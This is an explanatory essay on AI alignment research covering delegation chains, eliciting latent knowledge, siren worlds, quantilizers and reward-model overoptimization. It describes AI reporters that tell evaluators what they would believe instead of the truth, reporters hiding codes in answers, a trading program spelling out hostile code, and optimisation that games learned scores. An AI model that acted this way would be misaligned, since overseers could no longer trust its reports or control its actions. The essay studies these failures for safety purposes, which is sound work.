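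### Why Christiano changed his earlier version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for giving an AI a procedure for working out the right goal instead of stating the goal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) described what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution.

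According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, that version starts from a mathematical model of a single human brain in a specified environment with unlimited computing power. The imagined person could build pleasant surroundings, create a community of colleagues, think for as long as necessary and then output a number. The real AI would try to make that number as high as possible. It would only have to reason about what the process would output, without running the whole process.

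Participants in *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion in which Christiano took part, doubted that the person would stay on task, since someone alone with unlimited computing power might create an attractive companion and never do the work. Christiano raised the possibility that a person who realised they were hypothetical would change their views about whether hypothetical people matter.

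Another participant asked whether the AI could learn anything useful from such a definition. The brain scan in it could be replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the original. The definition could still pick out exactly the same goal by including instructions to search for the matching scan. People could still say that the goal probably opposes torture, but an AI that had only the definition could not work this out.

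Christiano later gave two similar reasons for the change. An AI able to acquire power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and the imagined people were so unlike real ones that they might reach different or bad conclusions. The newer version uses people who live in the real world, protected by their AI. It relies on easy predictions about those people and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. It also avoids questions about mathematics too complex for people to check, which realistic ELK methods might not answer.

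A critic replied that a long chain might still reach people in worlds the AI considers very improbable, and that an AI can seek power without being able to predict such people. Christiano answered that the chain should stay with people very similar to those who will actually exist, ideally indistinguishable from them. He added that the AI would reason about them only abstractly and could not predict any of their statements in detail.

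### What the AI has to preserve

Christiano and colleagues accept that no AI will predict in detail the opinions of someone at the end of a centuries-long chain, but they think it can choose well without doing so. A trustee can protect a child's inheritance without knowing whether the child will become a doctor or a sculptor. Similarly, the AI can keep people safe, acquire money and other influence on their behalf, and wait for instructions. It only has to understand that people in the future would be unhappy to find themselves powerless.

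This argument depends on several assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence. People must be content for AI systems to provide the basics, according to today's moral views, and otherwise mostly wait until later generations know what they want. Christiano and colleagues also assume that both the AI and the people in the chain can follow reasoning at least as complicated as the reasoning in their report.

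The assumptions that safety takes few resources and that people can wait come from an earlier idea of Christiano's. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that gains them similar influence. If this holds, people can take time to work out what they want without losing influence to unaligned AI.

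The longer two AI systems compete, the less growth one can give up to protect people without falling far behind. Suppose two systems start with equal resources, and one ignores human safety and grows its resources by 10% a year. If protecting people reduces the other's growth to 9%, it will hold about 39% of their combined resources after fifty years. If protecting people reduces its growth to 5%, it will hold about 9%. Christiano and colleagues note that if no AI can gain lasting influence, the aligned one loses nothing by concentrating on the near term, so the slower growth matters only when there is a competitor.

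Waiting can do harm even without a competitor, if some opportunities disappear in the meantime. In the discussion of the 2019 post, the researcher Wei Dai pointed out that gaining a similar amount of influence is different from getting a good outcome. Dai also saw a conflict between an AI respecting a person's short-term preferences and competing over the long term. People make mistakes about strategy, and an AI that follows preferences based on those mistakes may lose to one that doesn't.

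Christiano replied that the short-term preferences he had in mind were more like "make me money and make sure I stay in control of it" than "start a car company". Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano explained that he meant what people would prefer on reflection. Serving those preferences makes the AI more competitive, but the AI must then sometimes know better than its user what the user wants. The case for delegation is therefore strongest where that knowledge is simple, as with the wish not to end up powerless.

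### Honest answers and believable answers

The chain will fail at its first step if Maria gets false answers to her narrow questions. To get true answers, developers could add a component called a reporter to the predictive model. The reporter would read the model's internal state and answer questions about it. Developers could train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly when they aren't.

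Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. The direct translator converts what the model has worked out into human terms. For example, the model might track what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad. The translator would then find the diamond's position and give the matching answer. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the predicted footage and the AI's actions would believe, and answers accordingly.

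| What happens | What people can tell | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is safe | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | It is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the footage | It looks safe | "Gone" | "Safe" |

Training can use only cases like the top two rows, where both reporters get full marks. The owner needs the reporter in cases like the bottom row, but there the human simulator repeats the owner's mistake, so the owner is no better off than with the footage alone.

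If a case from the bottom row is labeled "safe" in the training data, the human simulator scores higher than the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues therefore want very few confident mistakes in the data, perhaps as few as one in a billion. AI critics could help by pointing out how a person might be wrong, so that doubtful cases get no label. But even if every label were correct, the two reporters would score the same.

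In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make training favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and gives a counterexample to each idea. One idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly between similar situations. For example, in a series of situations, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up entirely between two frames. The human simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "safe" at that point, while the direct translator's stays the same. However, a predictive model might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" would barely alter such a model's internal state but would reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers could jump too.

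Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers help a second AI with some task, on the theory that true information is more useful. A reporter could exploit this by hiding a code in its answers to questions people cannot check. These counterexamples show that a method could fail for some possible AI system, but not how often it would fail in practice. The Center gave prizes partly because defeating the better proposals required more pessimistic assumptions.

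Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the tie into a theorem in June 2026. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. They replace the human simulator with an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, whether or not the evaluator is a person. Their main result has these conditions:

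- The AI's reward in training depends on the evaluator's best guess about the right answer.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but would make some in at least one situation outside it.
- The training method is indifferent between all AI systems that do as well as possible in training.

Under these conditions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI, because both can do as well as possible in training and nothing else in the method favours either one. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer who is always right about the training examples. The AI could learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say, and its answers would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

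A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. Every AI that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is then an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest.

The main theorem shows that honesty cannot be guaranteed, but it does not show how likely dishonesty is. It also does not rule out methods that favour an honest AI in some other way, for instance by examining its internal workings as well as its answers. Real training methods usually find some solutions more easily than others, but nobody has shown that they find honest ones more easily. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of real systems. Honesty is not guaranteed even in this easier setting. They consider only questions about the values of variables, such as whether the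 sun was shining, and not questions about what causes what.

Researchers have since proposed ways to make training favor honesty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and includes that quality in the model's input. In use, the model then answers as if an ideal evaluator were checking. The model must still extend what it learned from real evaluators to cases that no real evaluator could check.

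*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that uses the same language for visible and hidden facts and is penalized for giving probabilities that contradict one another. The paper concedes that the predictor might contain beliefs that cannot be put into words and so would never appear in its explanations. Consistency also gives limited protection against a human simulator, which looks for a coherent story behind what the person sees. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a simulator can be consistent too.

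Testing such methods requires an AI that has information its overseer lacks. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to look for security flaws in code and to withhold what they found when the overseer seemed not to know the answer. They wanted the models to resist attempts to extract this information while still being able to find the flaws, and they argue that earlier test models had several shortcomings. So in late 2026, researchers were still building the tests needed to answer Maria's first question.

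### Changes nobody would notice

Even a perfectly honest reporter could fail to expose manipulation. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, someone who wants the world to make as many paperclips as possible designs a brilliant ten-second advertisement. A man watches it and forgets it. Five years later, after what seems to him like careful thought, he decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his life to making them. A narrow question about the day he saw the advertisement would reveal only that he was safe, fed and watching television. If he is one of the later judges in the chain, the final judge may approve of a world full of paperclips.

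Narrow questions cannot show whether an outcome came from ordinary chance or from a clever plan that works for reasons nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider what would have happened otherwise, averaging over futures that look equally good to the person choosing. Before seeing any advertisement, the man has no strong preference about which one he sees, so he would trust each resulting version of himself equally, and almost all of those versions would dislike a world full of paperclips.

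Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements. The man's later self rates the paperclip world at −10 after seeing any of 999 of them, and at +100 after seeing the paperclip-maker's. A chain that follows only what actually happens gives the paperclip world +100. The average over all 1,000 is (999 × −10 + 100)/1,000, or about −9.9, so the AI rejects that world without anyone having to understand how the advertisement works or even know that it was manipulative.

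The averaging has to include different choices by other people, such as the paperclip-maker's choice of advertisement, as well as different actions by the AI. The AI would have to answer questions about what might have happened if someone else had chosen differently, and Christiano and colleagues say getting it to do so may remain an open problem even if ELK is solved. They hope an AI that can reason about the manipulator's plans in general terms could reason about the alternatives in the same way.

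They also found a case in which averaging gives the wrong answer. Imagine that people can think clearly only in air with roughly its usual composition, and that in other air they go mad too slowly for an observer to notice. If the AI considers 100 possible atmospheres and only one keeps people sane, 99% of the later judges will be mad, and the average will reflect their opinions. Averaging gives little weight to any rare condition, whether it ruins good thinking, as a rare advertisement can, or is necessary for it.

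This problem can also arise in ordinary settings. If only one teacher in a thousand can explain why a common practice is cruel, an average over possible teachers will give almost no weight to her students' views.

Christiano and colleagues would let arguments about the conditions for good thinking override the average. One is that people reason best in surroundings similar to those they are adapted to, so the opinions of people breathing normal air deserve more weight. They avoid favouring whatever would happen by default, because the default may already include manipulators. An AI that was unsure could also slow some changes or shield people from them. Favouring familiar conditions seems sensible for air but helps less with the teacher, since an unusual lesson can depart far from what people are used to and still improve their judgement.

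### Who should judge a world

An AI that wants a high rating from future people can earn it by serving them well or by changing them so that almost anything pleases them. Changing them may be easier. Making money in a competitive economy is difficult, and people who have learned to be delighted with very little may give a higher rating than people who are rich and critical.

Christiano and colleagues therefore separate the person who judges a world from the people who live in it. A judge from one possible future would evaluate another by asking today's AI narrow questions about what happens there. If the AI manipulated the residents of the second world into being delighted, their delight wouldn't raise that world's score. The AI would gain nothing by manipulating them, and would do better to obtain the resources an outside judge would want them to have. Separation doesn't help if someone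 has manipulated the judge, so the proposal also needs the averaging.

The judge's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world under review. A judge who loves cities might give a low rating to a future of contented farmers. Christiano and colleagues call this one of several serious complications, though they think the basic idea can probably work.

Christiano has since described a problem that may be harder to avoid. People might look for signs that a possible future is their own and rate it above the others. A person in one of these futures may also grow wiser and realise that the AI made a serious mistake long ago. Reporting the mistake would lead the AI to choose a different action today, and that person would never exist, so a selfish judge might claim to be satisfied. Christiano said it was not clear how to handle this, and that many other ways of defining values face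 similar problems.

### Small errors along the chain

A chain with one link a day needs about 18,000 links to cover fifty years. If each link had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake that nobody later corrected, the chance that the whole chain avoids one would be about 16%. This count is pessimistic, because later people often repair earlier mistakes, but it shows how low the error rate per link must be in a long chain.

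Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could send the process off course, but reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. People's everyday choices affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on each day's self leaving the task to the next. Someone who wants to be careful can change slowly, with or without an AI. If people's future selves cannot work out what is good, even with better tools and many generations to try, Christiano and colleagues see little hope of anyone else doing it.

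This is a good answer to the objection that drift alone makes the chain worse than having no chain. But it doesn't show that the chain leads to a good outcome, which Christiano and colleagues say is not at all clear.

The chain also gives a person many more possible futures to choose from than ordinary life does. Maria normally gets one, shaped by a few decisions and a good deal of luck. With the AI's help, she might choose her favourite from millions of predicted successors, and the one who looks most trustworthy may be the one whose faults are hardest to see. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention the danger that a person chosen this way could be unusually likely to choose badly. They suggest that Maria might do better to delegate to a range of people than to her favourite alone.

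## The case for limiting how hard the AI searches for approved outcomes

Maria would be less likely to pick a successor with well-hidden faults if she chose from ten candidates instead of millions. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong applied the same argument to whole worlds in response to Christiano's early work on indirect normativity. He argued that an unlimited search through possible futures is a dangerous way to find a good one, whatever test the futures have to pass. He would still have people judge the outcomes but make the search for them less powerful.

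### Worlds that pass for the wrong reasons

Armstrong uses "inspection criteria" to mean everything an evaluator brings to an inspection: values, questions, summaries and clever checks on what is really going on. Even very good criteria are far simpler than a universe, so many different universes will get the same high marks, and they can differ enormously in ways the criteria miss.

Armstrong introduces siren worlds, attractive futures that conceal a catastrophe, by imagining a malicious AI that must carry out its instructions honestly and can choose only which worlds to show people. It might design a world that looks confusing and a little frightening at first. An inspector who studies the world further seems to gain a deeper understanding of what is good, and every doubt becomes another reason to approve. The suffering is hidden in details too complicated for the inspector to reach.

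The argument holds even without the malicious AI. Any siren world that someone could design is already one of the possible futures, so a search through all of them would find it.

Good worlds might be much more common than siren worlds, on the argument that making people happy is easier than faking their happiness, and that a siren world needs both the horrors and the machinery to hide them. Armstrong grants that this may be true, but he also worries about marketing worlds, which are optimised to impress the inspector whether or not they hide anything. People in a good world get on with their lives and don't keep showing an observer that they are happy. He imagines two superintelligent planners competing for an observer's approval. One looks after independent, happy people, while the other controls lifelike puppets that can display any feeling on cue. The second planner will probably get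 the higher score.

Extra filters don't remove the problem. Suppose a computer first checks a summary of each world, a second program examines the worlds that pass, and a person looks briefly at the winner. A strong search will find a world that has an excellent summary, satisfies the program and appeals to the person. Adding another check may change which world wins, but the winner will still be the world that best passes all the checks. A filter can still help. If it removes 999 of every 1,000 deceptive worlds and few good ones, people can safely search about a thousand times as many candidates.

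### Stopping the search early

Suppose, for illustration, that one random world in a billion is good, one in a trillion is deceptive, and the rest are plainly unacceptable. Suppose also that a deceptive world always scores higher than a good one, and that the AI picks the world with the highest score. The more worlds the AI examines, the more likely it is to find a deceptive one and choose it.

| Random worlds examined | Chance of ending with a good world | Chance of ending with a deceptive world |
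|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 99% | 1% |
| 100 billion | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 trillion | 37% | 63% |
| 10 trillion | less than 0.1% | more than 99.9% |

A small search usually finds nothing acceptable, and a very large one almost always ends in deception. With these numbers, the best search size is about 6.9 billion worlds, which gives a 99.2% chance of a good outcome. In practice, nobody would know the true rates, so nobody could calculate the best size.

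A commenter on Armstrong's argument suggested taking the first acceptable world instead, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own idea of fixing in advance how many worlds to examine. In the example, good worlds are a thousand times as common as deceptive ones, so the first world to pass is deceptive about 0.1% of the time. The search examines about a billion worlds on average, and nobody has to know the rates beforehand.

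Armstrong also proposed choosing at random among all worlds that people would rate as, say, "really great". This is a form of satisficing, which means accepting any good-enough option instead of looking for the best. In the example, this method also picks a deceptive world 0.1% of the time, because deceptive worlds no longer gain an advantage from their higher scores.

Armstrong also suggested considering only futures that follow from real choices. Twenty-five important yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support or which AI systems to turn on, lead to 2²⁵ possible futures, or about 33.6 million. If these were random worlds from the example, the chance that any was good would be only 3.3%. But they aren't random, because people have chosen decisions they believe matter, so Armstrong expects a good future to be much more likely among them. He adds that it is essential that none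 of the AI systems they might turn on is itself searching for whatever passes inspection, because then the short list of choices would include a very large search.

All these methods depend on deceptive worlds being rarer than good ones. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that developers may be more likely to build an AI with nearly the right values than one with exactly the right values. The future created by a nearly right AI might look excellent but lack something essential. If such futures were ten times as common as good ones, the first world that looked acceptable would be deceptive about 91% of the time.

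### When a hard search does worse than a random pick

The example assumes that deceptive worlds get the highest scores, which one commenter argued Armstrong had not justified. The world people approve of most is unlikely to be the best, but it need not be worse than average. If approval and true value were unrelated among acceptable worlds, the highest-scoring one would on average be as good as one picked at random. A harder search would then waste effort but do no harm.

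Armstrong therefore needs a stronger assumption, such as that gaining the last few points of approval means sacrificing things the evaluator doesn't check. His puppets are an example, since a planner that lets people be spontaneous gives up some control over what the observer sees. Similarly, in a city with a fixed budget, money spent on impressive hospital lobbies can't be spent on nurses. But pursuing what the evaluator checks can also produce some goods it doesn't check. A plan chosen only for low infant mortality, for instance, would probably also provide clean water. The argument is strongest where checked and unchecked goods compete for the same resources.

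The set of outcomes from which the random pick is drawn also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two robots that know nothing about what people want. One follows random instructions and falls over. The other is superintelligent and does all it can to maximise a random score, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. Random behaviour leaves most of the world as it was, while a strong search for an unrelated score can reach almost any outcome. The commenter had similarly noticed that if the random worlds are plausible ones, they already reflect people's efforts to make things go well.

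Marklund and colleagues turn this into a theorem about how much a designer must tell an AI before it can safely pursue an outcome without limits. The minimum amount of information is

(1/*a*) × *D*.

Here *a* is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might face. The outcome used is the one with the highest average chance. *D* measures how far the required level of safety is above what the AI would achieve by pursuing a random score. If the required level is 0.5 and a random score would achieve about 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the designer must then supply about 4 billion bits, and each choice a person makes between two outcomes supplies at most one.

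The bound is so high partly because the theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the AI no information about any other. But someone who knows hunger is bad in one city also knows it is bad in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same value, but they still assume that learning about one group reveals nothing about another. The theorem shows how an unlimited search could be catastrophic, but it doesn't show that one would be, because real values are probably easier to learn than the theorem assumes.

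*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, considers how far people's examples might generalise. One participant argues that a score can safely be a little wrong, but is dangerous if it is wildly wrong in unusual situations. The other suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy people might capture every aspect of happiness that matters. An AI might then fill the world with people running on computers, which this participant would accept, but not with unconscious puppets. The first replies that an AI can learn a concept without pursuing it, and expects training on ratings to produce an AI that pursues high ratings.

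Several commenters raised the more practical objection to Armstrong that no computer could search through whole universes. Christiano added that his original proposal used exhaustive search only to find mathematical descriptions of physics and human brains, never to look for good worlds. He also saw no reason to make the search more powerful than the judge.

The objection rules out listing every possible world, but an AI could design a world to win approval without doing that, just as an architect can design an impressive lobby without drawing every possible building. The important factor is how strongly the process selects for approval. Christiano's second point is harder to answer, because a judge that improves along with the search might keep up with it. Armstrong's argument applies when the search gets stronger but the judge stays the same.

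### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilizers offer a way to search harder than satisficing while limiting the possible harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how they work in a paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor. They start from a base distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. The AI ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from a top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. Ignoring ties, it chooses action *a* with probability

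- *P*(*a*) = γ(*a*)/*q* if *a* is in the top fraction *q*,
- *P*(*a*) = 0 otherwise.

When *q* is 1, the AI imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, the AI comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest score.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. If *c*(*a*) is any harm that the score leaves out, and it is never negative, then adding up over all actions gives

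expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of γ.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% can therefore cause at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. This holds even if nobody can say what the harm is. Suppose one in a million plans that people would propose leads to disaster. Picking from the top 1% limits the chance of disaster to one in 10,000. Picking from the top millionth gives no protection, because the bound rises to 100%.

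Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. *explained simply quantilizers*, an online explanation, recommends the approach to someone who can specify a safe way of acting but knows nothing about the possible harms except that they are never negative.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends using human behaviour as the base because people writing a score may forget to mention some mistakes, but shouldn't forget those they often make themselves. That seems reasonable for driving a car, but there is no record of people running a city with technology from 2060. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, because the method may keep much of the risk but not the benefits.

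Many small choices can also add up to something dangerous. Making two independent choices, each from the top eighth of options, can make a harmful pair 64 times as likely. Making one choice from the top eighth of all pairs limits this to 8 times. Taylor's example is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute while another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1. A million innocent-looking trades could spell out the code of a hostile AI, which the other computer then runs. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids the extra risk, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans. In a discussion published by Forethought, one participant described training a quantilizer at all as an open problem.

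### Experiments on over-optimising a learned score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a search relies too heavily on imperfect approval. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they replaced the human judge with a language model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest to imitate it. They then searched for answers that a smaller model scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

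Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score, much like choosing the top-scoring world. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the answering model so that it produces higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of the search by how far it moved the answers from the model's usual ones. Their measure, *d*, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The change in gold score closely followed

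- *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*,
- *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the initial improvement and β the later damage. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. For example, if the gold score peaked when choosing the best of 1,000 answers, the formula would predict no improvement left when choosing the best of about 50 billion. Nobody has tested a search that large, but Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

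Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in training, a search may favour answers so long that they become worse. The fall is also evidence that the learned score was not just noisy. If each score were the true value plus independent, bell-curve noise, selecting higher scores would always raise the true value, though by less than the scores suggested.

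Larger learned models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage. Models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. Penalizing movement away from the original answers had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not measurably improve the best gold score available at a given distance from those answers. Increasing the answering model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed where the gold score peaked.

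These results support Armstrong's view that a search can go wrong without anyone intending to deceive. However, they show only that ordinary answers got worse, not that the search produced hidden catastrophes. The experiment also treated the gold model as a perfect judge, so it left out differences between what people approve and what they want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and warned that the pattern might change once models could.

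Later work found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the answering model directly on people's preferences, without a separate scoring model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting a known fault related to answer length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-*n*. It also reports that retraining the learned score with fresh human feedback slows the damage, but that each round helps less.

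A judge that does better on a fixed test can do worse when a search relies on it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reasoned before scoring an answer with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed examples, but this advantage usually reversed when other models trained against their scores. Larger judges led to better results, even when they were already larger than the models they judged. The finding about larger judges gives some support to Christiano's idea of strengthening the judge, but the reversal means people should test a judge against a search before trusting it with one.

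### How much feedback a search needs

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how hard an AI can usefully search with a given number of human comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained scoring models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and tried searches of different sizes.

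The highest gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were accurate. It fitted slightly less well when noise changed about a third of the labels.

Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence allowed to the search, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, the average improvement can't exceed

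σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so strengthening the search or adding comparisons helps only if that term is the smaller one. Even in the most favourable case, with *p* equal to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Doubling the 3.8σ limit would take about a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting *K* to about ln(*pM*). For best-of-*n*, this means the number of candidates searched should be at most a few times the number of comparisons. An evaluator who made 5,000 comparisons could support a search through about 14,000 candidates, far fewer than the billions in the example above. This is a rough guide because the theory is most accurate for large numbers and nobody has tested it with human judges. Predicted worlds also resemble one another in ways that independent draws don't,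 which could let people learn more from each comparison.

### What a weaker search gives up

Marklund and colleagues prove that with even a little information about what people want, an AI can do better than it would by acting without information, if it uses a suitable score and limits its search by the right amount. They call this Goldilocks' Law. But they give no method for finding the right limit, and they accept that limiting an AI also limits the good it can do.

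Limiting the search may lose little when many plans are nearly as good as the best. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of 10 billion will be about 6.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a trillion about 7.1, so a rival who searches a hundred times as many plans gains only about 10% more. The limit matters more when the goal is a rare breakthrough. If one plan in 100 billion would cure a disease, a search through 10 billion has about a 10% chance of finding it, while a search through a trillion almost certainly will.

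A rival who searches too hard for approval may get worse results. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, nobody watching only the learned score could have seen the gold score start to fall. Customers and voters may have the same difficulty, so a company or government with an over-optimised plan could win their support before the plan's faults appear. A cautious competitor with a better plan would then lose.

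Some rivals also pursue goals they can measure directly, such as money or computing power. They have less reason to fear that a high score is misleading, so searching harder can give them a real advantage. They could use it to gain lasting influence over groups that search less hard. A cautious group could respond by searching hard for a faster chip or a cheaper battery while accepting the first good-enough plan for how people should live. MIRI mentions a similar idea, limiting an AI's impact only in selected areas. But even a search for cheap batteries can favour factories that poison a river if the score doesn't count the pollution.

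## The case for inferring what people value instead of asking for their verdict

A better way to score outcomes would count a poisoned river even if no evaluator saw it. Most people who want cheap batteries also want clean rivers, including rivers they will never visit or hear about. Some researchers conclude that we shouldn't ask people for a verdict on a displayed world, because the verdict measures how that world looks. They would have the AI infer what people value and apply that standard to the whole predicted world, including the parts nobody sees.

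In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a country the news rarely covers. He probably won't notice it, so he ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. He ranks worlds low if their pictures show mass graves, but those pictures most likely come from a news broadcast, so the AI may learn that he wants to keep genocides out of the news.

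Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead wouldn't help much. He would have to predict the consequences himself, with a worse model of the world than the AI's. Some actions might not fit into his model at all, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

### Values and the model they belong to

Wentworth models a person as choosing the action with the highest expected value of *u*(*X*). The function *u* measures how much the person values a state of affairs, and *X* stands for the variables in that person's model of the world. Most of these variables are latent, which means the person infers them instead of observing them directly. For example, our eyes detect light, and from it we infer trees, cars and other people.

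The person values the true state of these variables, which may differ from any estimate of it. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. People also value the happiness of strangers they have never thought about, but their behaviour can't show how much they care about a stranger whom their choices never affect.

The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, the variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in the AI's model. Some have a clear counterpart. For example, an alien with very different ideas could still recognise trees as a kind of thing, because examining one tree helps to predict what other trees are like. The happiness of ghosts probably has no counterpart, though some people care about it. If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions will contain that person's errors, but *u* may not be defined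 in the AI's own model.

Suppose Maria values her friend Ana's happiness. Maria models happiness as one thing that explains why Ana smiles, sleeps well and answers messages. The AI predicts Ana's behavior more accurately by using three quantities, each scored here from 0 to 10.

| Ana's situation | Mood from hour to hour | Satisfaction with her life | Progress on what she cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
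| The year of her wedding | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The year of her divorce | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training as a surgeon | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Living with an implant that keeps her content | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Maria says that Ana was happy in the year of her wedding and while training as a surgeon, but not in the year of her divorce. This rules out mood as what Maria means by "happy", because Ana's mood was low during the training. Satisfaction and progress toward Ana's goals both fit everything Maria has said. Maria may never have needed to decide which she meant, because until now nothing could keep Ana satisfied while everything Ana worked for fell apart. The implant can do that, so it is excellent if Maria means satisfaction and terrible if she means progress.

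### Taking a standard from the predictive model

Developers could act on this view in three steps: train a predictive model, extract what it has learned about what people want, and turn that into the score for plan search. The first step is the easiest because developers can compare forecasts with what happens, whereas nobody has a list of correct values to train on. A model that accurately predicts what people will buy, protest against and regret has probably learned something about their values.

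The model may have learned less about people's values than this suggests. If people act mostly on habit and passing impulse, there may be no stable values for it to learn. What they value may also depend on facts about their brains that the model doesn't need to predict their behavior. Even if the model has learned their values, the second step requires it to report honestly on a subject far larger and vaguer than whether someone tampered with a camera. A more modest version would collect honest answers to many narrow questions and build a standard from those, as the delegation chain tries to do.

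*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes a way to calculate the values of one person, the operator. One program finds the operator in the predictive model and works out how the operator would behave in many situations, including hypothetical ones. A second program compares possible sets of values, *U*, with that behaviour. Let *K*(*U*) be the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*, and let *r*(*U*) be the chance that a random way of behaving would serve *U* at least as well as the operator's does. In the basic version, the probability of *U* is proportional to

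2^(−*K*(*U*)) / *r*(*U*).

The formula favours values that are simple and that the operator's behaviour serves unusually well. Suppose a gardener waters her plants but sometimes forgets on Tuesdays. "She wants healthy plants" might take 20 bits to describe, and perhaps one in a thousand random ways of behaving would serve that value as well as hers does. "She wants healthy plants, except on the Tuesdays when she didn't water them" fits her behaviour better, so perhaps only one in a million would serve it as well, but it takes 40 bits to describe. The formula makes the first description about a thousand times as probable, so the AI treats the forgotten Tuesdays as mistakes. It could also misread a deliberate choice as a mistake, such as leaving one flower bed dry for the bees.

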